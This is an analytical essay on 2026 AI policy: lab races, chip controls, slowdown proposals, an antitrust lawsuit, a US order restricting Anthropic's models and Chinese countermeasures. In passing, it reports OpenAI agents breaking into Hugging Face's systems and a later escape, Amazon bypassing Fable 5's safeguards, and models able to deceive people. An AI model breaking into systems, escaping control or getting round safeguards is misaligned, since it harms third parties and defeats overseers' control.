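Amodei argues for combining restraint with chip controls because a lab can be careful only if its rivals are some distance behind. Suppose the best American models are four months ahead and a lab wants three more months to test one. The delay would cut its lead to one month. If chip controls extended the lead to ten months, the same delay would leave seven. The argument assumes that access to chips affects the size of the lead. Chhabra made that case to the Senate in December 2025, calling access to advanced chips and chipmaking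 tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn much from them. Current models can, and he argues that an extra year or two of research on them before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

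A longer lead over Moonshot does not protect Anthropic from OpenAI, and chip controls do not stop Anthropic from using its extra revenue to buy more chips and go faster. Amodei partly concedes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still thinks being in front is worthwhile, because other companies are more likely to copy the leader's safety practices.

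FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Weakens Safety Commitments as Competitive Pressures Mount* reports that Anthropic narrowed its promise to delay potentially catastrophic systems, so that the delay lasts only while the company believes it has "a significant lead". Under that policy, a longer lead would make a delay more likely. But Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and the lead that matters most is probably the one over OpenAI and Google.

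Others doubt that the race with China is what stops American labs from slowing down. Lawfare points out that Beijing discouraged its labs from buying H200s even though they were better than the Chinese alternatives, which is odd if China's overriding goal is to build the most capable AI as fast as possible. But China could also be accepting slower progress on models now to secure its own chip supply for later, which would only postpone the threat.

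Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but asks which capabilities it must lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks why we should assume that the American government would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and armies. Amodei would presumably reply that the time a lead provides is for making control possible, so the argument for a lead depends on the labs using the time that way.

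### The labs' offers to slow down

On July 28, 2026, a day after Amodei's statement on open weights, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

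Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that each lab might prefer that everyone slow down, but a lab that does so alone loses ground. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of an open letter by lab employees, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, or 9.8% of its staff, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

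The companies gave up nothing by signing the statement, since the tools did not exist. Even thezvi, who was delighted with it, did not expect labs to often be willing to fully "burn the lead".

Pressure grew in September, when a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, recounts. Four days later Amodei published his essay and proposed three steps:

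- outside evaluators work inside each lab with the same access as employees;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress;
- democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic promised to take the first step alone. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match it (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). In his essay, Amodei also repeated his requests for tighter chip controls, so he was asking for protection and offering restraint at the same time.

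Anthropic took on the burden of admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. A limit that binds every lab would be much less of a burden and might even help Anthropic, because the firm in front when everyone slows down is more likely to stay in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made the proposal. An agreed slowdown could be a form of protection, this time against American rivals as well.

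The labs have since taken modest steps. By November, evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. Amodei also proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their own successors, and a 14-day version was already running inside the company, according to the technology writer Michael Parekh. In the same month, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and cut its prices by 20%. This was consistent with the letter of Amodei's proposal, which explicitly allowed training and progress to continue, but customers would have seen little sign of a slowdown.

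OpenAI stopped some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and again in September after another escape. It paused because of these accidents, not because it had a comfortable lead over China.

### The antitrust waiver and the lawsuit

Labs that agree to slow down together risk breaking the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had warned of this in June. Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between labs or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

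On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the companies agreed on a slowdown that makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They say most of the coordination happened on September 12, when Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed with Amodei's essay.

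The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements. Executives' praise for the same essay on the same day does not clearly show that they promised each other anything. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the complaint also cites *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the government to act. The harm would also be hard to quantify, since nobody knows what models subscribers would otherwise have had.

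But if the labs did make such an agreement, safety might not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public. A common testing standard would be easier to defend than a limit on how quickly each firm may improve.

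The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask the government for rules or an exemption. The second point reflects a doctrine from a 1961 case, in which railroads had campaigned for laws that would hurt long-distance truckers. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not forbid this, even if the railroads wanted to destroy a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore lobby together for chip controls that hold back Moonshot, with little legal risk. But they face a lawsuit if they agree to slow down work on their own models, which is the restraint that is supposed to justify the protection.

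A waiver would fix that, but few people in Washington wanted to give one. Trump rejected the calls for regulation. In October his administration called the labs' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article describes a request for a broad exemption, not the narrow one in Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and want a different structure for safety talks. An American waiver would not protect the labs from European competition law.

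### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Firms that invite the government to restrict AI can't control whom it restricts. On June 10, 2026, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block dangerous AI models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would call the proposal an attempt to lock in Anthropic's dominance, but on June 12 the government acted against Anthropic.

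Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw its models. A source familiar with Anthropic said the demand came without warning. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the same capability.

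The Commerce Department then used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from others, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

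After two weeks Anthropic could offer Mythos 5 again, but only to certain federal agencies and companies, and Fable 5 was still unavailable on July 1. OpenAI scaled back its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, reports that Coinbase and Shopify were among the American companies using Chinese open-weight models by then. They used them mainly to save money, so the order may not have driven them away from Anthropic. But for a few weeks the US government was restricting the best American models while the Chinese ones remained free to download.

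No one had agreed in advance how serious a flaw had to be for the government to step in. A source told Axios that a standard for judging such flaws might have prevented the order (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026). The episode shows a risk of export controls, which give officials wide discretion and which Anthropic has spent years asking them to use against China.

Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University conclude that a company doesn't earn exemptions from the government's strategy by aligning with it. As scholars at a Chinese state university, they have an interest in discouraging that alignment, but Anthropic's experience in June fits their conclusion well.

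### China's countermeasures

Beijing has mostly responded to the labs' campaign with warnings. When American officials threatened sanctions over distillation in July 2026, China's commerce ministry called the threat "AI hegemony" and promised "all necessary measures" if Chinese interests were harmed. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) also reports the ministry's claim that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) recounts the ministry's attack on Amodei's essay that September. The essay proposed global coordination but also asked for a chip embargo, which made a favorable response unlikely.

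China has few direct ways to punish Anthropic and OpenAI, because they don't sell their models there. Retaliation hurts Nvidia first, because it wants Chinese customers. But American companies depend heavily on a few foreign suppliers for metals and equipment that data centers need, as Lehane admitted in his October letter. That month, China announced sweeping controls on rare-earth exports, then suspended them soon afterward under a trade truce. Renewed controls could delay the data-center construction that OpenAI wants to speed up.

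On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

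The draft could give Beijing a say in whether Moonshot may publish the weights of a successor to Kimi K3. If officials refused, Moonshot could still sell foreigners access to the model on its own servers. But American companies could no longer run the newest Chinese model themselves, their data would go to China if they used it, and no American host could undercut Moonshot's price. OpenAI and Anthropic would face a paid rival instead of a free one, even without a US ban.
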